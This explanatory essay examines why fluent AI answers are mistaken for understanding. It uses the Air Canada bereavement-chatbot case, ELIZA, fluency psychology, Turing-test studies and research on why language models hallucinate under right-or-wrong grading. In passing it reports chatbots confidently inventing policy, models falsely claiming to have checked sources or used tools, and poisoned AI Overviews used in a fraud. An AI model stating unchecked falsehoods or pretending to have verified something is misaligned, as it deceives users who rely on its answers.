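# When fluent AI answers stand in for understanding: errors from well-intentioned deployment of language systems

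## What is the problem, and why do good intentions not prevent it?

Organisations and individuals now use conversational AI to serve customers, explain legal forms, write reports and keep people company. Most of them mean well, and the systems often do the job. But an answer can still cause harm if it is wrong, or correct but unsuited to the person asking, and nobody checks it. Fluent answers can go unchecked because they sound competent whether or not the content is right.

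A Canadian small claims case shows how this happens. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, quotes part of the reply, which said that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by applying "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Air Canada did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for $794.98 and a return ticket for $845.38, applied for the refund within the week, and then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". A year later, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including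 $650.88 in damages.

Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website, and the chatbot's reply did link to that page. The tribunal was not persuaded, because the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

### Chatbots, language models and understanding

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a program. The program may follow rules written by hand, or it may be a language model, which has learned from a large amount of text to produce likely continuations. The developer of such a model then trains it further to answer as an assistant. OpenAI (2022) described this further training in its post introducing ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the model, and OpenAI adjusted the model to favour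 the kind of reply they ranked highly.

Air Canada never told the tribunal what sort of program its chatbot was, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. Official-looking prose on an official website was enough to mislead him. In a case known to involve a language model, the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass asked ChatGPT whether she and her partner needed a visa for Puerto Rico. She said in a video that it told her no, and NDTV covered the video in *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* in August 2025. Spanish citizens do not need a visa for a short visit, but NDTV explained that they do need an ESTA, an online travel authorisation. Airline staff would not let the couple board without one.

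If Caldass asked only about a visa, the answer was true, but it still failed her. In the working sense of "understanding" that this failure suggests, someone understands a rule when they can state it, apply it to the case in front of them, and check and correct what they have said about it. A travel agent who understood the entry rules would hear "do we need a visa?" as a question about what the travelers need to board the plane. A clerk who understood the bereavement policy would notice that the advice contradicted the linked page.

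People who can state a rule well can usually also apply and check it, so a reader has decent grounds for taking a good statement as a sign of that ability. A program can state a rule well without being able to apply or check it. This causes practical trouble whether or not machines can understand anything, which some people doubt. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz, quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, argues that AI does not understand the world because it does not inhabit it.

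### From a wrong answer to a harm

A wrong answer does no damage by itself. If a chatbot puts a wrong date in a draft and an editor fixes it, the cost is a minute of the editor's time. For real harm, several things have to go wrong in a row:

1. A model produces a plausible error. (A simpler program can do the same, as Air Canada's may have done.)
2. The form of the answer hides the error. The refund advice was polite and specific, with a deadline and the name of a form to fill in.
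3. A reader accepts it. Moffatt bought two tickets on the strength of it.
4. The organisation has removed the person who would have caught it. Where an employee would once have answered, or read the answer before it went out, the reply now goes straight to the customer.
5. Someone bears the cost. Moffatt carried it for fifteen months, and a less persistent customer would probably have carried it for good.

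An invented policy is hard to spot when it arrives through a company's own support channel. It looks like the real policy, as the payments trade site PYMNTS noted in *Courts to Companies* (2026), and the customer has nothing to compare it with. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the broader point within days of ChatGPT's launch, in a post that VentureBeat reported in December 2022. He wrote that people can spot a wrong answer only if they already know the right one.

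Having a human in the process also offers less protection than it seems to. On the day of the first booking, Moffatt spoke by telephone to an Air Canada representative, who quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. The tribunal found no evidence that they discussed applying for the fare after the trip. The representative could have corrected the chatbot's mistake but apparently never heard about it.

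### Honest error, fraud and misaligned systems

A fraud can look just like an honest mistake to the reader. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported an FBI allegation that an Oregon man manipulated Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with its search results, so that women would take him for an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. If the allegation is right, the women trusted a confident summary much as Moffatt trusted a confident reply, but in their case somebody had planted the falsehood and profited from it. Propaganda is similar, since its author wants people to believe it.

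No one intends the harm caused by a good-faith error. Air Canada would have preferred its chatbot to give the right rule on bereavement refunds. Most defences against misuse are designed to detect bad actors or suspicious requests, so they are poorly suited to preventing errors that arise from innocent questions like one about a refund.

Researchers also study misalignment, in which systems act on aims their developers did not intend. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, treats "misaligned actions" as a separate class and gives deceiving the user about tool use as an example. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. When a chatbot falsely states that it has looked up the policy, it may have produced the sentence simply because it was a likely one in that context, or because training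 rewarded the pretence. A developer would need to know which, since the repairs differ. The refund advice and the visa answer can both be explained without a hidden aim, though, and a system with no aims could do the same damage.

### Why good faith is not enough

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, the first limitation it listed was that the model "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company has since added a note above the post saying that ChatGPT has evolved substantially, but one of the reasons it gave for why the problem was hard to fix is still worth knowing. Training a model to be more cautious also makes it decline questions that it could have answered correctly. A well-meaning deployer (the organisation that puts a system in front of users) can easily get this trade-off wrong, because it wants to help people and refusals look unhelpful.

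Raicu, in *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post* (2024), complained that chatbots sound certain while their caveats stay small, and that people kept hearing chatbots described as an accessible source of information on health, voting and tax. Some promoters had the decent intention of helping people who could not afford a lawyer, but someone without a lawyer is also badly placed to notice when legal information is wrong.

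Deployers are often not much better placed than users to judge the answers. They try the system, read some answers, and find that they read well, which is the same evidence that misleads users. Staff who know the subject can judge the answers better, but a shortage of such staff is a common reason for wanting a chatbot, so few may be available to check the answers in a trial.

Even a manager who can recognize every wrong answer may see none in a small test. Suppose that 3% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and the manager tries 20 questions. If the answers are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54%. Over 100,000 questions from the public, the same chatbot will give about 3,000 wrong answers.

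| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance of no error in 20 questions | Chance of no error in 100 questions | Wrong answers in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3% | 54% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 100 |

At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 right answers in a row rule out only error rates above roughly 14%. This also assumes that the manager spots every error. If the manager misses half of them because they read well, a chatbot with a 3% error rate will appear to make no mistakes in about 74% of such trials. A better model does not remove the difficulty, because it makes fewer mistakes and a short trial is even less likely to reveal one.

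The calculation is simplified, because real errors are not spread evenly. A chatbot that has the refund rule wrong may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about refunds, and a trial that never touches refunds will miss it. Many errors are also harmless, and the other 97,000 answers are right, some of them given to people who would otherwise have waited on hold or given up. Whether 3,000 errors are too many depends on how much harm each one does and on what people would have got instead, including from human staff, who also make mistakes. A deployer who saw no errors in the trial has no reason to ask whether there will be too many.

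Developers worry about the same arithmetic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where each *p* is the probability that a given query produces the failure. Even when every *p* is small, this chance approaches 1 as queries accumulate. The paper notes that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Its experiments concerned dangerous requests and power-seeking behaviour rather than refund policies, but the formula applies to any kind of failure.

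An AI product that is right nine times out of ten can still be wrong millions of times a day if enough people use it. The start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches for the New York Times and found that 91% of Google's AI Overviews were correct with the newer of two Google models, up from 85% with the older one, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". Starting from more than five trillion searches a year, the New York Times estimated in *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* that the overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That is too high, because most searches show no overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found overviews on 13.7% of the queries it sampled, which would lower the estimate to very roughly seven million an hour.

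In a better test, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, although one behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast. They had about 1.3 million conversations, which few deployers could match.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask when a developer has tested enough. A developer can fix the failures it has seen, but other kinds may remain undiscovered. After every test, their procedure updates an upper limit on the probability that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. Testing stops once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, whereas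 an ordinary statistical guarantee would no longer hold if the developer checked repeatedly and stopped when the result looked good. A cheap automatic judge can do part of the marking. The method still needs, at least some of the time, someone who can reliably tell a failure from a good answer, and this is the expensive part because fluent errors are hard to spot.

Alaska's court system ran into this problem while trying in good faith to build a chatbot that would guide people through probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. NBC News, in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), reported that a three-month project had taken well over a year, partly because of answers such as a suggestion to seek legal help through the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. The team wrote 91 test questions, found that running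 them and having people review the answers took too long, and cut the list to 16 (15, according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026)).

If the chatbot had a 3% error rate on typical questions, a test of 91 such questions would produce no wrong answers about 6% of the time, and a test of 16 would produce none about 61% of the time. The Alaskan questions were not typical, because the team deliberately kept some that the chatbot had previously got wrong. That is a sensible way to check that old mistakes stay fixed, but it does little to find new ones.

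The team's care helped. The team caught the law school error before the public saw it, and the court system gave up on making the chatbot match its human facilitators. The chatbot went live in January 2026. In its guidance, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the Alaska Court System warns that the chatbot may make mistakes and asks users to check each answer against the linked web pages. That is a fairer warning than Moffatt got, but it leaves the last check to a recently bereaved person who came to the chatbot because the pages were hard to follow.

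## Why do people take fluent text for understanding, and for human work?

People credited a program with understanding more than half a century before ChatGPT. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which held typed conversations like a psychotherapist. It contained almost no information about the world, and its rules for playing a therapist filled about two journal pages. The tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of how it converses is called the ELIZA effect.

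### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA worked from a script, which was a list of keywords with rules for taking a sentence apart and rules for building a reply from the pieces. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects the patient's own words back. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, printed a sample conversation in which the user at one point types "You don't argue with me." The script at the end of the paper shows how the program got from there to its answer:

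1. It read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in its keyword dictionary, swapping first and second person on the way. "You" became "I" and "me" became "you", which left "I don't argue with you". The original "you" also counted as a keyword.
2. It tried the patterns listed under that keyword in order. The first to fit was: any words, then "I", then any words, then "you".
3. The pattern cut the sentence into four pieces, the first of them empty. The third piece was "don't argue with".
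4. It took a reply template attached to the pattern, "Why do you think I ... you", and put the third piece in the gap.

ELIZA then typed "Why do you think I don't argue with you". If the user had typed "You don't florble with me", the same steps would have produced "Why do you think I don't florble with you".

ELIZA's scripts ranked keywords, so a script that put "everybody" above "I" could answer "I know everybody laughed at me" with "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" usually mean someone specific, and he wrote that small piece of psychology into the rule himself.

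If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier. At the end of the sample conversation, the user says that her father is afraid of everybody and then types "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and had fallen back on a stored sentence about "my boyfriend", but the reply reads like a therapist's insight. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that any continuity readers had seen before that last line was an illusion, because each reply answered only the sentence just before it.

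The published sample conversation seems to be genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how engineers restored ELIZA from code in Weizenbaum's archives. With the 1966 script, the restored program reproduced the conversation except in two places, where the recovered code lacked a feature that the script needed.

ELIZA's role as a therapist mattered a great deal because people assume that a therapist has a reason for his questions. If you tell a psychiatrist about a boat trip and he says "Tell me about boats", you don't suspect that he knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum saw that users were supplying the knowledge and insight that the program seemed to have. He admitted that one of ELIZA's main aims so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and he wanted later versions to reveal their misunderstandings so that users could correct them.

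### How good is the evidence from the 1960s?

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many, or what it took to convince them.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In 1967, Weizenbaum told this story to show how convincing the program's illusion was, adding that she of course knew she was talking to a machine. In his 1976 book, he used it to make a stronger point, recalling how deeply people became involved with the program and how "unequivocally they anthropomorphized it" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024).

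This is one man's report of one request, and the request has a more ordinary explanation. Someone typing about her private life may not want her boss to read it, whatever she thinks of the machine, just as people want privacy when they write a diary. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role, so those who confided in DOCTOR were partly following his instructions.

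Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret machines, not to make a chatbot. His 1966 paper proposed making the program worse in a controlled way to see when users stopped believing in it, and telling people they were talking to a machine to see what they concluded about it. He never ran these experiments. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how users worked to make sense of a chatbot's replies, but never published the research. This left mostly anecdotes as evidence. Natale (2018), in *If software is narrative*, describes how competing stories about ELIZA came to shape arguments about AI that went well beyond what the program did.

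### Three explanations from psychology

Shrager also argues that believing ELIZA understood was not a sign of a faulty mind, and later research mostly supports this. People interpret everything that is said to them, usually successfully, and they interpreted ELIZA's replies in the same way.

One line of research holds that people respond socially to anything that gives social cues, even when they know it is not a person. Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reran experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. After a session with a computer tutor, participants rated the tutor more kindly when they gave the rating on the same computer than when they gave it on a different one, much as people are more polite to someone's face. They did not think the computer had feelings. The finding may no longer hold. Heyselaar (2023), in *The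 CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the study, found no such politeness, and suggested that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new to people. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give far more social cues, so the failed replication does not settle whether people respond socially to them.

A different explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance, and the less legible ones at chance. The colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, so ease of reading itself seems to have affected their judgements. That a well-organised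 paragraph has the same effect is a reasonable guess, but still a guess.

People may also reason more deliberately that clear prose must come from clear thinking. *AI and its consequences for the written word* quotes the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line that what is dimly said is dimly thought, and suggests that admirers of language models have turned it into "what is clearly said is clearly thought". The second claim does not follow from the first.

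A third explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. He argued that listeners assume speakers follow certain rules, including the maxim of quality, which is to say only what you believe and have evidence for. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI answers persuade people partly because of this assumption. They compare this effect with research on witnesses, which finds that people rely on how confident a witness sounds even when the testimony contradicts itself.

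Grice's account fits the Air Canada case best. A clerk who tells you that you have 90 days has normally looked the rule up or remembers it from frequent use, because people rarely make up a specific number. The account also covers the remark about boats, where the patient assumes that an odd question must have a point. If this is the main reason people believe chatbots, telling them that nobody has checked the answer should help. Such a warning would do less to correct a bias towards legible text, which readers do not notice in themselves.

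### Can people tell machine text from human text?

Mistaking a machine's text for a person's is a different error from thinking the machine understands. It matters most where text isn't labeled as human or AI work, as in a job application or a consultant's report.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, tested whether people could tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones, using short texts like those on job, home-rental and dating sites. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people did little better than guessing. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but these signs were unreliable. When the researchers selected machine text that had these features, participants rated it as human more often than text that people had written. The language models were older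 than ChatGPT.

In a Turing test the judge can also ask questions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes and then pick the human. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and analysed 1,023 games. Some models got only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, while others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention.

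In a later round, every game lasted fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of games in which the questioner picked the machine as the human. A system that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
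| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute studies, questioners picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over the real person, 73% of the time. Shrager had written that language models, like ELIZA, can appear to understand only briefly before they lose track of the conversation. The longer games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, are hard to reconcile with that claim.

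Across the same two studies, people picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time, and the ELIZA effect does not fully explain why. Jones and Bergen read the transcripts and found that many of these people chose ELIZA because it failed to behave like an AI. One did not think that an AI "would be so rude". A 1960s program now sometimes passes for human because people expect machines to be helpful and articulate. GPT-4o, which was both, scored no better. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a participant was the real person.

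So fluency alone no longer convinces people that a human is writing. The persona worked partly by making the models less polished, and most deployed chatbots write in the polished style that questioners tended to recognize as a machine's. The questioners could also compare the model with a real person, which someone reading a single report can't do.

Questioners who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at picking the human. Experience does seem to help with longer texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five people who used such tools heavily for writing, and the group's majority vote was wrong about only one article. The two results are compatible because an article gives a reader much more to go on than chat messages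 of at most 300 characters from a model told to use slang. Most people cannot recognise AI writing from short texts, but some practised readers could do so when given whole articles, at least with the models of early 2025.

Even a perfect detector of machine text would not solve the more common problem of deciding whether to believe the text. A customer using a chatbot, for example, already knows that a machine wrote the answer.

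### Judging by form, and the effect of displayed reasoning

Loru and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in large language models*, coined the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when people believe an answer because it looks plausible instead of checking it. They had six language models rate the reliability of news sites and compared the ratings with those of two professional services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They also had the models and a group of non-experts follow the same procedure: choose criteria, fetch content from the site, and justify a verdict. The models' ratings often agreed with the professional ones, but the models and the non-experts relied on different criteria. The researchers suspect that the models use associations between words where a person would weigh the context, and they see epistemia as the resulting danger.

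The word is useful, but the experiment supports only part of what people now use it for. It compared how models and people judge a news site. Finding out whether somebody who reads the model's verdict comes away with an illusion of knowledge would need an experiment on readers.

Lack and colleagues discuss a newer feature that could strengthen the illusion. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. Products often show users these steps or a summary of them, which a smaller model may have written, but users may see only a label such as "analysing". The steps can make the final answer more accurate, but they may not describe how the model arrived at it.

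According to the paper, people defer to such a system only if two conditions are met. First, the system must seem able to reason, and so to be something they could trust with a judgement. The steps it displays give that impression. Second, they must think the system knows better, which the reputation of computers for precision and objectivity encourages. The ability to reason is not enough by itself, since most of us would not ask a passer-by to work out a drug dose. Users may then assume that a system that did well on one task will do well on related ones. A program that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans may be poor at finding rarer diseases, whereas a doctor's skill at the first is some evidence of skill at the second.

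The paper is an argument and contains no new data. Its evidence from everyday use is, by its own account, largely anecdotal, and its support comes from studies of other kinds of explanation, many of them in medicine. In one study, clinicians saw AI explanations that conflicted with known medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin diagnosis, explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI's advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. The paper also cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see a Google AI Overview click through to its sources. This is weaker support, because people with a trivial question have little reason to click.

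Lack and colleagues conclude that asking models to give users reasons for their answers "should be actively discouraged". That is stronger than the evidence supports, because the reasons can also expose a mistake, such as a misread question. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to show people the same right and wrong answers with and without the reasons and count how many wrong ones they accept.

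### Is it a mistake to talk to a machine as if it understood?

It is often reasonable to treat a machine as if it had beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting a thing's behavior this way the "intentional stance". A chess player who thinks "the computer wants my bishop" is doing this, and plays better for it than someone who tries to follow the program's calculations. The player can do this without believing that the computer wants anything.

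The same approach works with chatbots. Telling one "you've misunderstood, I meant the return flight" generally gets a better answer, and it is hard to think of a more practical way to say it. Despite their worries, Lack and colleagues accept that words like "knowing" and "understanding" can help people use these systems and delegate to them well. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, likewise call the stance pragmatic for dealing with computers, but they warn scientists who use language models to simulate human societies that believable dialogue does not make a simulation valid. On this view, Weizenbaum's secretary may have been under no illusion, just as Nass's participants knew that they were being polite to a machine.

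Weizenbaum himself was less strict in 1967 than his later reputation suggests. He argued that no person ever fully understands another, that we settle for understanding within "acceptable tolerances", and that what is acceptable depends on the purpose. By that standard a program can understand a request well enough to book a flight and not well enough to advise on a bereavement. (He came to believe that there were tasks machines should not be given at all.)

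The stance becomes risky when people carry over expectations that hold for human speakers but not for the machine, such as that whoever quotes a rule has read it, or that a speaker who says "I've checked" has done so. People can hold these expectations without any theory about machine minds, so it is hard to correct them by explaining that the machine has no mind. Moffatt only had to assume that an airline's website would give the airline's own rules. He did not have to believe that the chatbot understood bereavement fares or anything else, and a reminder that he was talking to a program would not have changed his assumption about the website.

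## Why do language models state false things with confidence?

Language models are less reliable than people at admitting when they don't know something. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the OpenAI computer scientist Adam Kalai three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) used the birthday test to introduce a mathematical account of where hallucinations come from. Nature published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The team argues that the first stage of training produces some errors even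 under ideal conditions, and that these errors persist through later training because the usual tests reward guessing.

### Why grammar is easier to learn than birthdays

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Spelling, grammar and polite phrasing follow patterns that recur millions of times, so a base model learns them well. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can work out Kalai's from other people's. If the training text never mentions his birthday, the model has learned only that a date comes after "was born on", but it will complete the sentence as smoothly as it would for Einstein, whose birthday appears in many places. This is a large part of why fluency is poor evidence of accuracy in a model's answers.

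Falsehoods in the training text add to a model's errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if every training document were true. Their proof has to account for models that never err, such as one that answers everything with "I don't know" or one that only repeats true sentences from its training data. Both are bad at matching the whole range of text that people write, which is the purpose of pretraining.

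### The link to a yes-or-no question

The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to look at a finished statement and decide whether it is a valid output. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count that as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". Kalai and colleagues show that

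generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than |E|. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that is above the probability threshold and the share of real text that is. It measures a weak form of miscalibration. A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right.

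The factor of two arises because true statements make up only half of the test. Suppose the model gives some true statements too little probability, so the test marks them invalid. If δ is small, the model still produces low-probability statements about as often as they appear in real text. Few of those can be true, because there are few true statements and each gets little probability, so the rest must be false. Each percentage point of these mistakes on the test therefore corresponds to two points of false output. The opposite mistake is accepting a false statement, which means the model gives it a high probability and so writes it fairly often.

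If a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and treats all 365 dates as equally likely, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It gets half of the test wrong, and δ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model guessing at random among 365 dates is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

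Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model put too much or too little probability on the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, which is what training optimizes for. So the procedure that makes a base model good at predicting text also makes it guess where the text provides no basis for an answer.

### The singleton rate

Putting a number on this requires knowing how many facts a model has never seen, which Kalai and colleagues estimate with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The singleton rate applies this method to training data by measuring the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, leaving out any that say "I don't know".

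If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, then a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many other birthdays will come up that the training data never mentioned, and those are where the errors are expected.

"About" covers some correction terms. For facts with no pattern, the full result is that, with at least 99% probability,

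error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million birthday examples and δ at zero, the corrections take off two percentage points and leave a guaranteed error rate of 18%. With one million they take off about twelve, and the guarantee drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the singleton rate, so for large N the estimate is close from both sides.

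The training text repeats the capitals of countries constantly, so their singleton rate is near zero. The minimum error rate given by the formula is therefore also near zero, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because a calibrated base model will produce the phrase about as often as the text does, and not specifically for questions it can't answer correctly.

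Kalai and colleagues attribute other errors to a poor model of the task rather than to rare facts. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time instead of 1. Models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

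### Can a model avoid hallucinating altogether?

A language model can avoid stating falsehoods if it is free to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give a trivial example, a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound on errors is consistent with this, since it implies only that a model that makes no errors must have a large δ, their measure of miscalibration, and developers don't have to keep δ small after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain from those.

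Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, conclude instead that hallucination is inevitable. One proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. But the proof excludes the option of answering "I don't know". Another proof goes through all possible models and constructs a set of "correct" answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. This shows that no model can be right about everything. It also treats "I don't know" as a failure equal to a false statement, though the two are very different outcomes for somebody asking about a refund.

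The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as a hallucination. A list with a calculator attached would be useless for most of what people ask, so the example does not show that a broadly useful model could avoid false statements without unacceptable drawbacks. But current models can say "I don't know", and they could say it more often.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

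After pretraining, the developer turns the base model into an assistant through post-training. Several methods used at this stage reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think it persists because of how developers measure progress.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering is the better strategy however small *p* is. Even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. The guess also has to be specific, since "sometime in autumn" earns nothing when the expected answer is a date.

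Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that were prominent on leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing factual errors.

The effect of this on a ranking can be seen in two small OpenAI models from 2025, which Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below give their results in percent, and the scores per 100 questions are calculated from those percentages.

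| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 |
| No answer | 2.6 | 63.2 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Score if each error costs 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score if each error costs 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

The o4-mini model had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Knowledge does not explain the difference, because when the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly (21.8% against 20.2%).

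### A scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a threshold such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

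*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess is worth +0.6. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which does not fit its own formula and would make guessing worthwhile from 67% upwards. The Nature version has 3.)

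| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% sure | At 80% sure | At 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
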